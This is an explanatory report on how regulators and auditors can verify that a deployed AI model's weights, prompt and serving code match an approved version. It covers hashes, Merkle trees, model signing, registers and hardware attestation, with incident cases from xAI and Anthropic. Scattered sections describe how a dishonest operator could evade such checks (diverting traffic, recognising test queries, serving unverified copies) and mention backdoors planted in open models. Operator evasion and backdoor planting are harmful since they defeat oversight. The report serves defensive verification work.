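# Verifying that a deployed AI model's weights have not changed

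## What a freezing rule asks a checker to prove

An AI chat model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. Training sets the weights by running enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the model predicts the text well. Training then ends and the developer deploys the model. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that a released model does not typically learn from its users. It works with whatever fits into the current session and keeps nothing for later ones.

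A freezing rule requires the operator, the company or state that runs the model, to keep the deployed weights identical to an approved version until the responsible authority approves a new one. A checker, who may be a regulator, an auditor, a customer or a foreign government, then has to find out whether the operator has complied. The checker will seldom get to see the weights, because most operators guard them as trade secrets or, where the model serves an army or an intelligence service, as state secrets.

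### How weights reach users, and what can change them

An operator stores a model's weights as files. At two bytes per weight, a model with eight billion weights takes up about sixteen gigabytes, and the largest models are many times bigger. To serve the model, a program copies the files from storage into the memory of GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so the program divides it among several, and a popular service needs many such groups, often in different data centres. Routing software sends each request to a group with room for it, so two identical questions may reach different machines holding different copies of the weights.

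Identical copies of a model can give different answers to the same question. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the probabilities behind a reply shift slightly with the hardware, the software, and the other requests the GPU is processing at the same time. A checker who gets two different answers to the same question therefore learns very little about whether the weights have changed.

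Several things can change the weights after approval. The operator may retrain the model, or fine-tune it, which means a shorter round of training on selected examples. It may leave the main files alone and attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights that alters the model's behaviour. With continual learning, the model would update itself from use, so its weights would change constantly. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no laboratory had yet released a general-purpose model that does this, although the coding company Cursor was already updating its Tab model several times a day. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, would shrink the sixteen-gigabyte model to four gigabytes at four bits per weight. It rewrites nearly every byte and changes the answers slightly. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that some providers may quietly quantise their models to save money,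 or switch to lighter models at peak hours. An engineer may also load last month's files onto one group of machines by mistake, or an insider may plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off.

A model's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same. Most chat services place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before whatever the user types. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, in January 2026 the company made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt, and the model kept its name. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users of the X platform got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, attributed two to rogue employees and one to a bad update. A rule that freezes only the weights permits these changes, so an authority that cares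 about the prompt has to include it in the approved version.

### Why freeze a model, and what users now take on trust

A freezing rule helps keep safety tests applicable, since a test describes the version that the testers examined. As Wilf-Townsend notes, an audit before release cannot cover abilities that the model acquires later. Freezing also limits drift and variation. If a model adapted to each user, there would soon be at least as many versions as users.

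Commercial customers already get a softer form of the same promise. Many operators offer version-pinned endpoints, which are addresses where a customer's software can send requests with the assurance that one particular version will answer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has told customers in its documentation that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change. According to a later edition, the names of its models from the 4.6 generation onward no longer include a date. With or without a date, the name is a label that the operator attaches. OpenAI instead warns ChatGPT users, in *What to expect when models change*, that the underlying models evolve and that even subtle changes may affect how they work.

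Chauvin and colleagues observe that developers build products on pinned endpoints, researchers run experiments on them, and regulators assume after an initial compliance assessment that the same model is still being served. They write that none of these groups has had a practical way to verify this. They tracked the probabilities that 189 endpoints returned over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, though their method cannot distinguish new weights from new server software. Thirty-four of the suspected changes were to models with openly published weights. Anyone can inspect those weights, but doing so does not show which weights a given server is running.

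### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same value, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same value. If *b* stands for the bytes of an approved file, its fingerprint is *h* = H(*b*), and anyone who later finds a file with the fingerprint *h* can treat it as the same file. Chauvin and colleagues found that a single step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights of a small model by a distance of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and a single step of adapter training moved them about three thousand times less. Saving either change to the file produces a new hash. An operator can publish the hash without revealing the weights, but the hash doesn't show how the model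 behaves.

A digital signature ties a hash to a person or institution. The signer signs the hash with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this hash. If a safety institute signs the hash of the approved version, the operator cannot later pass off another hash as the approved one. But anyone who steals the private key can sign anything, and a signature remains mathematically valid after the authority withdraws its approval, so someone has to keep a record of withdrawals.

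Attestation extends the idea from files to a running machine. Some processors can set up a trusted execution environment (TEE), which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes as an isolated environment that encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only for computation. The isolation is meant to hold even against the machine's own operating system. When software loads into the TEE, the processor computes a hash of it, the measurement, and signs a report containing that measurement with a key bound to the hardware. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, sets out what the distant party does next. It uses the chip maker's certificates to confirm that a genuine processor signed the report, and then compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash it expects to see. A random number that the checker supplies, and that the processor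 signs along with the rest, stops an operator from replaying an old report. (RAND also uses "attestation" for broader assurances about a model's performance or fairness, which are a different matter.)

The reference value is the weak point when the weights are secret. A checker who can obtain the software can compute this expected hash independently. With secret weights, the checker must get it from someone else, usually the developer, and so learns only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE", as Imamura puts it.

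### Five claims inside one sentence

"The model has not changed" sounds like one statement. A checker who wants to rely on it needs evidence for five:

1. The record of approval identifies one exact set of files.
2. The safety tests ran on those files.
3. This server loaded those files, and nobody has altered them since.
4. The answers in question came from this server.
5. No other version serves the same users.

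Fingerprinting, signing and registering the approved version provides the evidence that the record is exact. For example, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that a public agency that scores grant applications with AI should sign a document containing hashes of the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the program that runs them, then place it in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. The agency could not then decide after a dispute began which configuration counted as correct.

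A registered fingerprint can be exact but belong to the wrong model. Developers save many intermediate versions during training. If the testers examined one version and the operator registered a later one, every subsequent hash check would succeed, but the test results would describe a model that was never deployed. Linking the fingerprint to the safety tests prevents this, but it is difficult to do without revealing the weights. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that fingerprinting the model during development and again during use could prove that the deployed model is identical to the tested one. Their scheme depends on control over the hardware that runs the model.

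Evidence about the server must tie the fingerprint to the running machine, both when the weights load and afterwards. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), which describes a system for running a confidential adapter, sets two conditions for loading. The file's hash must match the approved hash, and the model software must use the same bytes that passed the check. The system therefore builds the model from the copy it has just hashed in memory instead of reopening the file, which someone could have swapped in the meantime.

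Designs differ on whether to check the weights again once the model is running. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result for every later answer. This takes little computation, but the checker must then rely on the TEE's isolation. *AttestLLM* (2025), written for models that run on users' own devices, rechecks a few randomly chosen layers at a time during use. More frequent checks take more computation. Harack and colleagues caution that attestation by itself cannot fully guard against what an operator does after the report is sent.

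Even perfect attestation of a server does not prove that a particular reply came from it, and the user, who sees only the text, cannot tell. *Trusted Model Environment* addresses this by having the hardware sign a statement that binds together the model's hash, the input, the system prompt and the output. Without such a statement, a trusted party with access to the approved version can rerun it on recorded inputs and check whether the outputs match the recorded ones. Monitoring the public interface is a weaker way to check that replies come from the approved model, but it does not require the operator's cooperation.

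The hardest claim to establish is that no other version serves the same users, because it is a negative. Suppose an operator runs one group of servers exactly as approved, attests it faithfully, and sends evening overflow traffic to a quantised copy elsewhere. The first four claims are true of every answer from the approved group, but many users still get the other model. Harack and colleagues note that a state can show it has a capability by demonstrating it, whereas showing that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence of different kinds. Part of their answer is to count computing power. Because it is finite, the more of it a checker can tie to declared work, the less remains for anything undeclared. This search for other copies is a separate step, and it covers only hardware that the checker knows about. It covers even less when the weights are public. Fine-tuning takes relatively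 little computing power, and Harack and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to govern fully once weights have spread widely. For an open model, a freezing rule can realistically cover a named operator's service but not the copies that others hold.

### Who is on the other side

How much evidence is enough depends on whom the checker is dealing with. Three cases recur at every step of the check.

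A careless but honest operator tries to comply but sometimes fails, for example when one data centre misses an update or an engineer picks the quantised file by mistake. This operator will run whatever checks the rule prescribes and report the results truthfully, so hashes its own staff compute at loading time provide much of the evidence a checker needs. The checker has to make sure that the checks happen on every machine and that someone reads the results. An honest company may still have a dishonest employee, as the Grok incidents suggest, which is a reason to require signatures from more than one person.

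An operator with a motive to cheat might serve a cheaper model than the approved one, or deploy an improved version without waiting for approval. Its own hash reports are worthless as evidence, since it can send the approved hash while running something else. Imamura designs for a developer who may present forged or outdated reference values, or combine certificates from different versions. The operator can also learn to recognise a checker's test questions and send only those to the approved version, an evasion that Chauvin and colleagues foresee for their own method. Harack and colleagues use the cryptographic term "covert adversary" for a party that will break the rules wherever it expects to get away with it. Checking such a party requires evidence from something it does not control, such as the signing key inside a processor, or from tests whose timing and content it cannot predict.

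Attestation depends on the chip maker and on the physical integrity of the chip. A government whose rival owns the data centre, and perhaps has influence over the manufacturer, must therefore consider that attestation could be forged, and will want some evidence that would hold up even if it were. The inspected state, in turn, fears that equipment installed by a foreign inspector might leak the weights or reveal what its military does with them. Harack and colleagues treat this conflict between openness and security as the central political difficulty for some AI agreements. One remedy they consider is a neutral data centre that both sides have verified, though they do not expect it to provide certainty. They cite George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, who testified in 1988 that no verification is absolute but that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles could be verified effectively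 through successive layers of procedures.

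## Fingerprinting, signing and registering the approved version

Every later check compares something with the record of the approved version, so the authority first has to decide what that record covers. A chat service depends on much more than its weight files, and the operator can change the other parts without changing those files. The other parts include a configuration file, which gives the number and size of the model's layers, a tokenizer, which cuts text into the short pieces (tokens) that the model reads and writes, and, in some services, an adapter. They also include the system prompt and the sampling settings, which control how the software picks each next token from the probabilities that the model computes. Finally, there is the serving code, including the compiler that translates it into instructions for a particular chip.

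### Same weights, different behaviour

On 8 July 2025 the chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which was active for 16 hours and which xAI said was independent of the underlying language model, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that an outdated instruction had accidentally entered the system prompt and led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts around it, including extremist ones. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). If xAI's account is right, Grok's weights had the same hash before,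 during and after those 16 hours, so a register of weights alone would have shown no change. Combined with attestation of the servers, however, such a register would have let outsiders test xAI's claim that the model was not at fault.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces several weeks of degraded answers from Claude to three infrastructure bugs. One, a routing error that began on 5 August, sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Another, a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

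The remaining bug was in the compiler. Claude computes its token probabilities at 16-bit precision, but the compiler moved some operations to 32 bits for speed. Different parts of the calculation could therefore produce different most probable tokens, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. This exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a chip handles together), so the same question could work on one request and fail on the next.

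Hashes of the servers' files would have caught little of this. The routing error sent requests to the wrong machines, but the files on those machines may have been as Anthropic intended. The TPU setting would have changed a configuration hash, and the new sampling code would have changed a code hash, but routine updates change hashes too, so a checker could not have told from the new code hash whether the code was worse. The faulty compiler operation had been there all along, so no change in a hash would have revealed it.

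In the spring of 2026 some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes. On 4 March the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, a setting that governs how long the model works on a problem before it answers. On 26 March it shipped a faulty change that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped final answers at 100 words unless the task needed more. None of these changes affected the weights, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) states. They also did not affect the API, the interface through which other companies' software reaches the model. The tool sends the effort setting with each request, so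 a checker who put test questions directly to the API would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic had tested the new prompt line for several weeks without finding a problem. Its later investigation used a broader set of tests and found an evaluation on which two models did 3% worse.

The strictest response to such cases would be a single hash over the whole service, but this would work badly because operators change serving code constantly, sometimes to repair it. Anthropic shipped its fix for the 2025 routing error on 4 September, and the fix took until 18 September to reach all customers on Amazon's cloud. If approval had depended on a single hash, each repair would have voided it. The authority would do better to keep separate hashes, require the one for the weights to stay the same, and have the operator log each new hash of the prompt, the settings and the code. The rule can then specify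 which of those changes need permission.

### Different bytes, nearly the same model

Developers usually split a large model's weights among many files, called shards. If an engineer divides the same weights into thirty shards instead of fifteen, every file's hash changes although the weights do not. Converting the files to another format has the same effect. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), points out that model hubs, the websites that distribute models, often carry one model in several formats. Closed models may need several sets of files too. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, with separate optimisations for each platform, and divides its models among tens of chips or more.

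A checker can avoid many false alarms by hashing tensors instead of files. A tensor is a block of weights with a fixed shape, such as the grid of numbers in one part of a layer. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, a draft standard, proposes two formulas. For a smaller model, the fingerprint is the hash of all the tensors joined end to end in a fixed ("canonical") order:

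weight hash = SHA-256(tensor₁ ‖ tensor₂ ‖ … ‖ tensorₙ)

For a larger model, the software hashes each layer's tensor separately and combines the results in a Merkle tree. With either method, the fingerprint doesn't depend on how many files hold the weights.

The draft leaves the canonical order undefined, and the formula has a gap. A tensor of two rows and three columns can contain the same bytes as one of three rows and two columns, so a hash of the bytes alone would be the same for both. A sound version would hash each tensor's name, shape and number type together with its contents. Number type matters because converting weights from 16 to 32 bits doubles the bytes even though it preserves every value exactly. A canonical form can specify one type and convert to it before hashing. Quantisation to four bits discards information, so no convention about order or type can reproduce the original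 hash. The quantised model needs its own fingerprint and evidence that it came from the approved weights.

A file hash can reveal added malicious code that a tensor hash would miss. Many developers have distributed models in a format called Pickle, which can run arbitrary code when someone opens the file, and attackers have hidden malicious programs in such files. A tensor hash covers only the numbers, so a malicious Pickle file with the right weights would pass. Tensor hashing also requires a program that reads the format correctly, and the checker has to trust that program or write another. A register can easily hold both kinds of hash. Checking the file hash protects the machine that loads the model, while the tensor hash identifies the same weights after someone has repackaged them.

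Some tools test whether models are similar rather than identical. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes the Model Provenance Kit, which estimates whether two models share an origin. It first compares their architectures and classes pairs with identical specifications as related. If that is inconclusive, it compares features of the weights that survive fine-tuning, such as the geometric relations among the numbers that represent each token. This helps a company find out where a downloaded model came from. It is unsuitable for enforcing a rule that freezes the weights, because it can class a fine-tuned copy as related to the approved version when the checker needs to detect the change. It also requires access to both sets of weights.

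### A Merkle tree for 140 gigabytes

With one hash over the whole model, a checker has to read every byte again to verify any part of it. A Merkle tree removes that burden. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models inside secure hardware, gives the example of a model of 140 gigabytes. Its software cuts the data into blocks of 4 KB, or 4,096 bytes, and computes a 32-byte hash of each. That makes

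140 × 10⁹ ÷ 4,096 ≈ 34.2 million blocks.

A 4 KB block has room for 4,096 ÷ 32 = 128 hashes. The software therefore packs the hashes 128 to a block, hashes each of these new blocks, and repeats the procedure until only one is left:

34,179,688 data blocks → 267,029 hash blocks → 2,087 → 17 → 1

Hashing that last block gives the root, a 32-byte value that depends on every bit of the model. The four levels of hash blocks take up about 1.1 gigabytes, or 0.8% of the model. The proportion hardly varies with model size because each level is 128 times smaller than the one below, which makes the total about 1/127 of the data. Tinfoil measured the same 0.8% on models from 549 megabytes to 554 gigabytes. Packaging a 183-gigabyte model and building its tree took about four minutes, and the largest model took about thirteen. An operator has to do this only once per version.

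To verify one data block, a checker needs the block and 16 KB of hashes, stored in the four hash blocks on its path to the root. The checker hashes the data block, finds the result in the first hash block, then hashes that block and repeats the process up to the root. If the last hash equals the registered root, the data block belongs to the approved version. With a tree that joined hashes in pairs, the checker would need only 26 hashes, or 832 bytes, but would have to go through 26 levels instead of four.

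Checking random blocks therefore takes little work. If someone has altered a fraction *f* of the blocks and the checker draws *k* at random, the chance of missing every altered block is about (1 − *f*)ᵏ. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports an experimental attack, BadEngram, that planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, which include its weights. If those changes filled just 0.02% of the blocks, a checker would need about 15,000 random blocks, some 60 megabytes, for a 95% chance of hitting one. Detecting smaller changes would take larger samples, and only a full hash gives certainty. The calculation also assumes that the operator hands over blocks from the copy in use, but a dishonest operator could answer every request from an untouched copy of the approved files.

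The root hash depends on how the model's files are packaged as well as on the weights. Tinfoil's hash tree covers a disk image containing those files, so its software first puts the directories into a standard arrangement. Without that step, two people who packaged the same model could get different root hashes.

### What a published hash gives away

An operator can publish the root of a secret model without exposing the weights because nobody knows how to recover a hash function's input from its output. Guessing also fails, because a guess with even one wrong weight produces an unrelated value that doesn't show how close the guess was. Cryptographers call the published root a commitment because it ties the operator to one file without revealing the numbers in it.

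The public does learn other things from published hashes. A series of hashes shows when the operator changed the model. Two services with the same hash run the same files, even under different brand names. If a company sells an unaltered open model under its own label, anyone can download the original, compute its hash and see that the two match. A thief can also use a published hash to prove to a buyer that a stolen file is the genuine model.

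More detailed records reveal more about a model. With one hash per layer, outsiders can see which layers changed between versions. If the developer started from an open model and left some of its layers unchanged, outsiders may also be able to identify that model. This can be commercially sensitive. Help Net Security reports that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi 2.5, from a Chinese start-up. Sharif's format also has fields for the number of layers and parameters, which developers of closed models often keep private. An operator can avoid most of this disclosure by publishing only the root and giving the detailed hashes to the authority in confidence.

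Short files need more care because an outsider may be able to guess their contents and check each guess against the published hash. Suppose an operator publishes the hash of a settings file with three values. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, runs from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.01. Another setting has 100 plausible values, and a third has 50. An ordinary laptop can hash all of the roughly one million combinations (201 × 100 × 50) within seconds and find the match. A system prompt is longer, but xAI publishes Grok's, and anyone who had the old text and suspected a particular new sentence could check it the same way. Adapters are much smaller than the main weights but still contain far too many numbers to guess.

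The standard remedy is to join a random 256-bit value *r*, called a salt, to the file *f* before hashing, and publish H(*r* ‖ *f*). The operator gives *r* to the checker, who can then verify the file, while an outsider would have to guess *r* as well as the contents. The salt has to stay the same for as long as the file does. If the operator changes it each week, the published hash also changes, and nobody without the salt can tell whether the file changed. Even when done properly, salting prevents outsiders from seeing that two services use the same prompt.

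### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

For signing the hashes, CoSAI recommends the OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation, a software industry body, introduced in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), who helped to design it, explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that a single signature covers all the files of a model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. With separate signatures, a recipient would have to collect and check every one, and files from different versions could end up together. CoSAI's paper fills in the steps:

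1. The signing program hashes each file, several at a time if the model is large. For extremely large models it can also hash portions of a file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest and puts the manifest into a canonical form, so that the same list always produces the same bytes. It can add a root hash at this point, which lets other documents refer to the whole model by one value.
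3. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement, a standard layout for claims about software, which ties each file to its hash.
4. It signs the statement and stores it, with the signature and the material for checking it, in a small file separate from the model.

Because the signature is separate, the developer does not have to alter the model or wait for each file format to support signatures. The statement can also hold other fields, such as a model card, which is the developer's description of the model and its test results.

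To verify the model, the recipient checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. The check fails unless everything matches. Files that the manifest leaves out are a weak point, and CoSAI suggests that model hubs could reject a model that comes with unlisted components. IBM's instructions for verifying its Granite models exclude two housekeeping items that belong to the download tool. These exclusions are harmless, but a checker should read any exclusion list closely, because an operator can change an excluded file without breaking the signature.

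OMS leaves the choice of key to the signer. The simplest option is a bare key pair, but the recipient then needs another way to know whose key it is. A self-signed certificate attaches a name to the key, but only the signer vouches for that name. Large organisations can use certificates from their own internal authority. CoSAI warns that attackers who obtain a traditional long-lived key can sign malicious files with it, as happened when attackers got malicious code into SolarWinds' signed software updates.

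The remaining option avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the procedure. The developer, or the automated process that trains the model, logs in through an identity provider, much like signing in to a website with an existing account. Sigstore's certificate authority ties the certificate to that identity, and the signing program uses it to sign the model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a transparency log. The developer publishes the model with proof that the log contains this entry, so anyone can verify the signature long after the certificate has expired.

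The recipient now has to trust several other parties. Someone who takes over the developer's login can sign a model in the developer's name. The log records the forgery, but someone has to check the log to notice it. The PyPI page for the signing software, *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, advises signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity. A forger who had Sigstore's own keys could also issue false certificates. The project distributes its keys through a root of trust, described in Sigstore's *Security model*, which follows an established design for protecting keys against theft and substitution. An organisation that wants no public trace of its signing can run a private Sigstore service, but then the public cannot check the log for forged entries.

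### Who signs models today

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. The catalogue marks these models with a badge, and users can check them with open-source software and a certificate downloaded from NVIDIA. An attacker who controlled the download site could replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a careful user would download the certificate once and keep it. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, but CoSAI recommends also signing them at the end of training, because an insider could tamper with a model in between.

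IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore. The verification command accepts only one IBM address as the signer's identity, so a valid signature from anyone else fails. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing software.

These signatures serve people who download the files. In joint guidance summarised by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies that do so to confirm a model's origin by signature before testing its behaviour, and to record an unsigned model as an open risk, because testing cannot establish what a file is. In recent research that supports this advice, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in an open model from Alibaba, and concluded that almost nothing companies now run would detect one. Comparing the file with a signed original would reveal the change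 at once, but users who reach a closed model through a website have no file to compare.

Sharif's draft aims to cover that case too, with signed records that run from the training data through the weights to each answer. He submitted it on 31 March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, but it is a long way from becoming a standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents that last at most six months, and this one, by a single author, was due to expire on 2 October 2026. Its handling of keys would trouble a regulator. The provider publishes its current keys and its notices of compromised ones on its own website, and after a grace period it moves retired keys to its own archive. An investigator looking into a year-old answer would therefore depend on the company under investigation for the key.

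### From a developer's signature to a register

A developer's signature does not show that any authority accepted the files. A regulator could countersign to record its approval, since CoSAI's scheme lets any party add a signed claim about an existing model. The regulator would check the developer's signature, confirm that the hash belongs to the model the testers examined, and sign a short statement approving that hash from a certain date and on certain conditions. It needs only the hash to sign, but confirming that the hash matches the tested model is much harder without the weights.

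The authority can keep these statements in a register, which could hold the following for each version.

| Entry | Who supplies it | How the checker uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Root hash of the weights and the hashing method | Developer | Compares it with the value from the server |
| Hashes of the prompt, settings and code, with a salt where needed | Developer | Looks for changes outside the weights |
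| Signatures from the end of training and from publication | Developer | Confirms that the files stayed the same in between |
| Countersignature, date and conditions | Authority | Confirms the approval |
| Status and successor version | Authority | Finds out whether a matching hash still counts |

Requiring signatures from both the developer and the regulator limits the damage from a stolen key, because a thief with one key could not produce the other signature. Losing the regulator's key would be more dangerous than losing a developer's, because the regulator uses it to approve every developer's models. For the most important keys, Sharif recommends tamper-resistant hardware and procedures that require several people to act together.

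A signature cannot show whether its key has been stolen. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) makes this point about keys extracted from processors, and it applies equally to a regulator's key. A register can limit how far back the doubt extends. If the authority learns in June that its key was stolen in April, it can revoke everything signed since April and keep older approvals valid. This works only if the dates are reliable, and a thief could put a false date on a forged approval. A transparency log solves this problem because a forged approval would have no entry from before the theft.

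When the authority withdraws an approval, it cannot delete the entry from a log that only grows, so it adds a new entry that ends the approval. A checker must then fetch the current register directly, since an operator could offer a copy from before the withdrawal. Even a current register does not stop a server from running the withdrawn model. OPAQUE, a company that specialises in running AI on isolated hardware, has published a preview of a standard that also controls access to the model. Its Weight Custody Manifest keeps a model encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets conditions signed by the model's developer, and the developer can withdraw access later. OPAQUE wrote it to protect developers from their customers, but a rule could require the regulator's signature among the conditions. The public test suite checks the protocol's logic on artificial evidence, so it does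 not show whether a particular machine is secure.

Each new version of a model needs its own entry in the register. CoSAI says developers should sign a model again after any retraining, fine-tuning or quantisation. Each new signature can refer to the previous model, so a checker can trace the sequence of versions. Anthropic's repair in September 2025 took two weeks to reach every platform, and new weights could take as long. During that period, the authority would have to accept both the old and new hashes, with an expiry date for the old one. Otherwise, a compliant operator would be in breach on every machine still waiting for the update.

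A hash or signature check shows only whether the files matched the approved version when they were hashed. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures when a developer uploads a model, when a company deploys it, and when anyone uses it to build another model. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that builds this check into Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many machines. Tinfoil argues that someone who controls the underlying machine can still alter the disk after the check has passed, so its own system uses dm-verity, a part of Linux, to verify each block of data as the server reads it. A dishonest operator could also pass the check without altering the disk, by verifying the approved files in one folder and serving users from another.

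## Binding the fingerprint to the running server

In remote attestation, the processor does the hashing instead of the operator's staff. Unless someone physically attacks the chip, this lets a checker verify remotely what software a machine started with. The weights are harder to verify this way because a server normally loads them after the processor has finished hashing.

### One attestation, step by step

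Suppose a regulator's computer connects to a server that, according to the operator, runs the approved version.

1. The regulator's computer sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The processor already holds the measurement. When the trusted execution environment started, the processor hashed the initial contents of its memory before any software there could run, and it keeps the result where that software cannot alter it.
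3. The server passes the challenge to the processor, which puts it into a report beside the measurement and signs the whole report.
4. The regulator's computer checks the signature with the chip's public key. It then checks the key itself, by following a chain of certificates up to a root certificate that the chip maker publishes and by consulting the maker's list of revoked certificates.
5. It compares the measurement with the reference value and decides whether the chip's firmware is recent enough to trust.

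*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* writes the core of the exchange as

σ = Sign(*sk*; H(code), *n*)

where *sk* is the secret key inside the hardware and *n* is the challenge. A wrong *n* means that the operator has replayed an old report, and a wrong H(code) means that other software started. If the signature fails, the report did not come from a genuine chip.

Deciding whether to accept a server with outdated firmware can be difficult. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, the researchers rented a cloud machine whose platform reported its security status as "OutOfDate". Their strict policy rejected the machine, so they wrote a more lenient one for the experiments. A regulator who rejects such machines could shut down a compliant service because its cloud provider was late with an update, but one who accepts them has to trust firmware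 that may have known vulnerabilities.

The regulator can compute the reference value itself if it has the server program's source code, which it can read without seeing the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, recommends a general-purpose program that contains no secrets of its own and receives and decrypts the weights at run time, so everyone concerned can audit the source. They also need assurance that the running program was built from that source, since whoever controls the build could add something. The paper's preferred remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the source separately and gets exactly the same bytes.

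Someone still has to read the code. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* says that a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit. Publishing the hash in a transparency log does not guarantee that anyone inspected the software, but it keeps an operator from deploying a malicious build and hiding it.

### TDX, SEV-SNP and the GPU

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP both isolate a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, from the physical machine that hosts it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) describes SEV-SNP as relying on similar mechanisms to TDX. Intel's older SGX protects a single program, so a checker has less software to trust, but large AI programs are harder to run under it. With TDX, the checker has to trust everything inside the virtual machine, including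 its operating system.

An operating system starts in stages, so a single hash of the initial memory doesn't cover all of it. TDX therefore has additional registers that software can add to but never reset. Before each stage starts the next, it hashes the next component and updates the register:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the component)

The final value depends on every component and on their order. The server sends the checker a log of what it loaded, and the checker repeats the calculation and compares the result with the signed value. If the operator left something out of the log, the two values would differ. SEV-SNP provides one launch measurement and no registers for later stages, so recording those stages requires additional software inside the virtual machine.

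*Bilateral Protection* tested the TDX procedure on real hardware with three normal starts and two tampered ones. In one tampered start, the researchers replaced the program with one that reported the original's name. In the other, they changed the boot parameters. The checks rejected both before the client or the model's owner had sent any secret. The test was small, but it covered the obvious ways an operator could cheat.

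A large model does its arithmetic on GPUs, which the CPU's isolation does not cover, so the checker needs evidence about them too. NVIDIA places a private signing key in each GPU during manufacture. NVIDIA's attestation service checks the GPU's signed report together with the TDX or SEV-SNP measurements, and compares them with a manifest of known good values. The GPU's report identifies the chip, its firmware and its configuration, but it contains no hash of the weights in the GPU's memory.

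The protection also depends on the GPU generation. According to Chrapek and colleagues, the H100 encrypts data travelling between the CPU and the GPU but not the GPU's own memory. It also leaves NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unprotected, so GPUs that share a model have to send their data through the host to keep it safe. The Blackwell generation encrypts both the memory and NVLink, and NVIDIA supports up to eight connected Blackwell GPUs in this mode. This matters for a freezing rule because someone who can alter data travelling between GPUs can alter the model's answers without touching the weights or the measured software.

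Eight Blackwell B200 GPUs together have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. A service that spreads one model over several machines must also protect data on the network. Chrapek and colleagues report that confidential H100 machines in the cloud could exchange only 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 for ordinary ones, because all data had to pass through the CPU.

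### The weights load after the measurement

The processor measures the memory as the virtual machine starts, when the weights are still on disk, so an ordinary attestation report would look the same whichever model the server later loads. For example, the general-purpose program that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend can run many different models with the same measurement.

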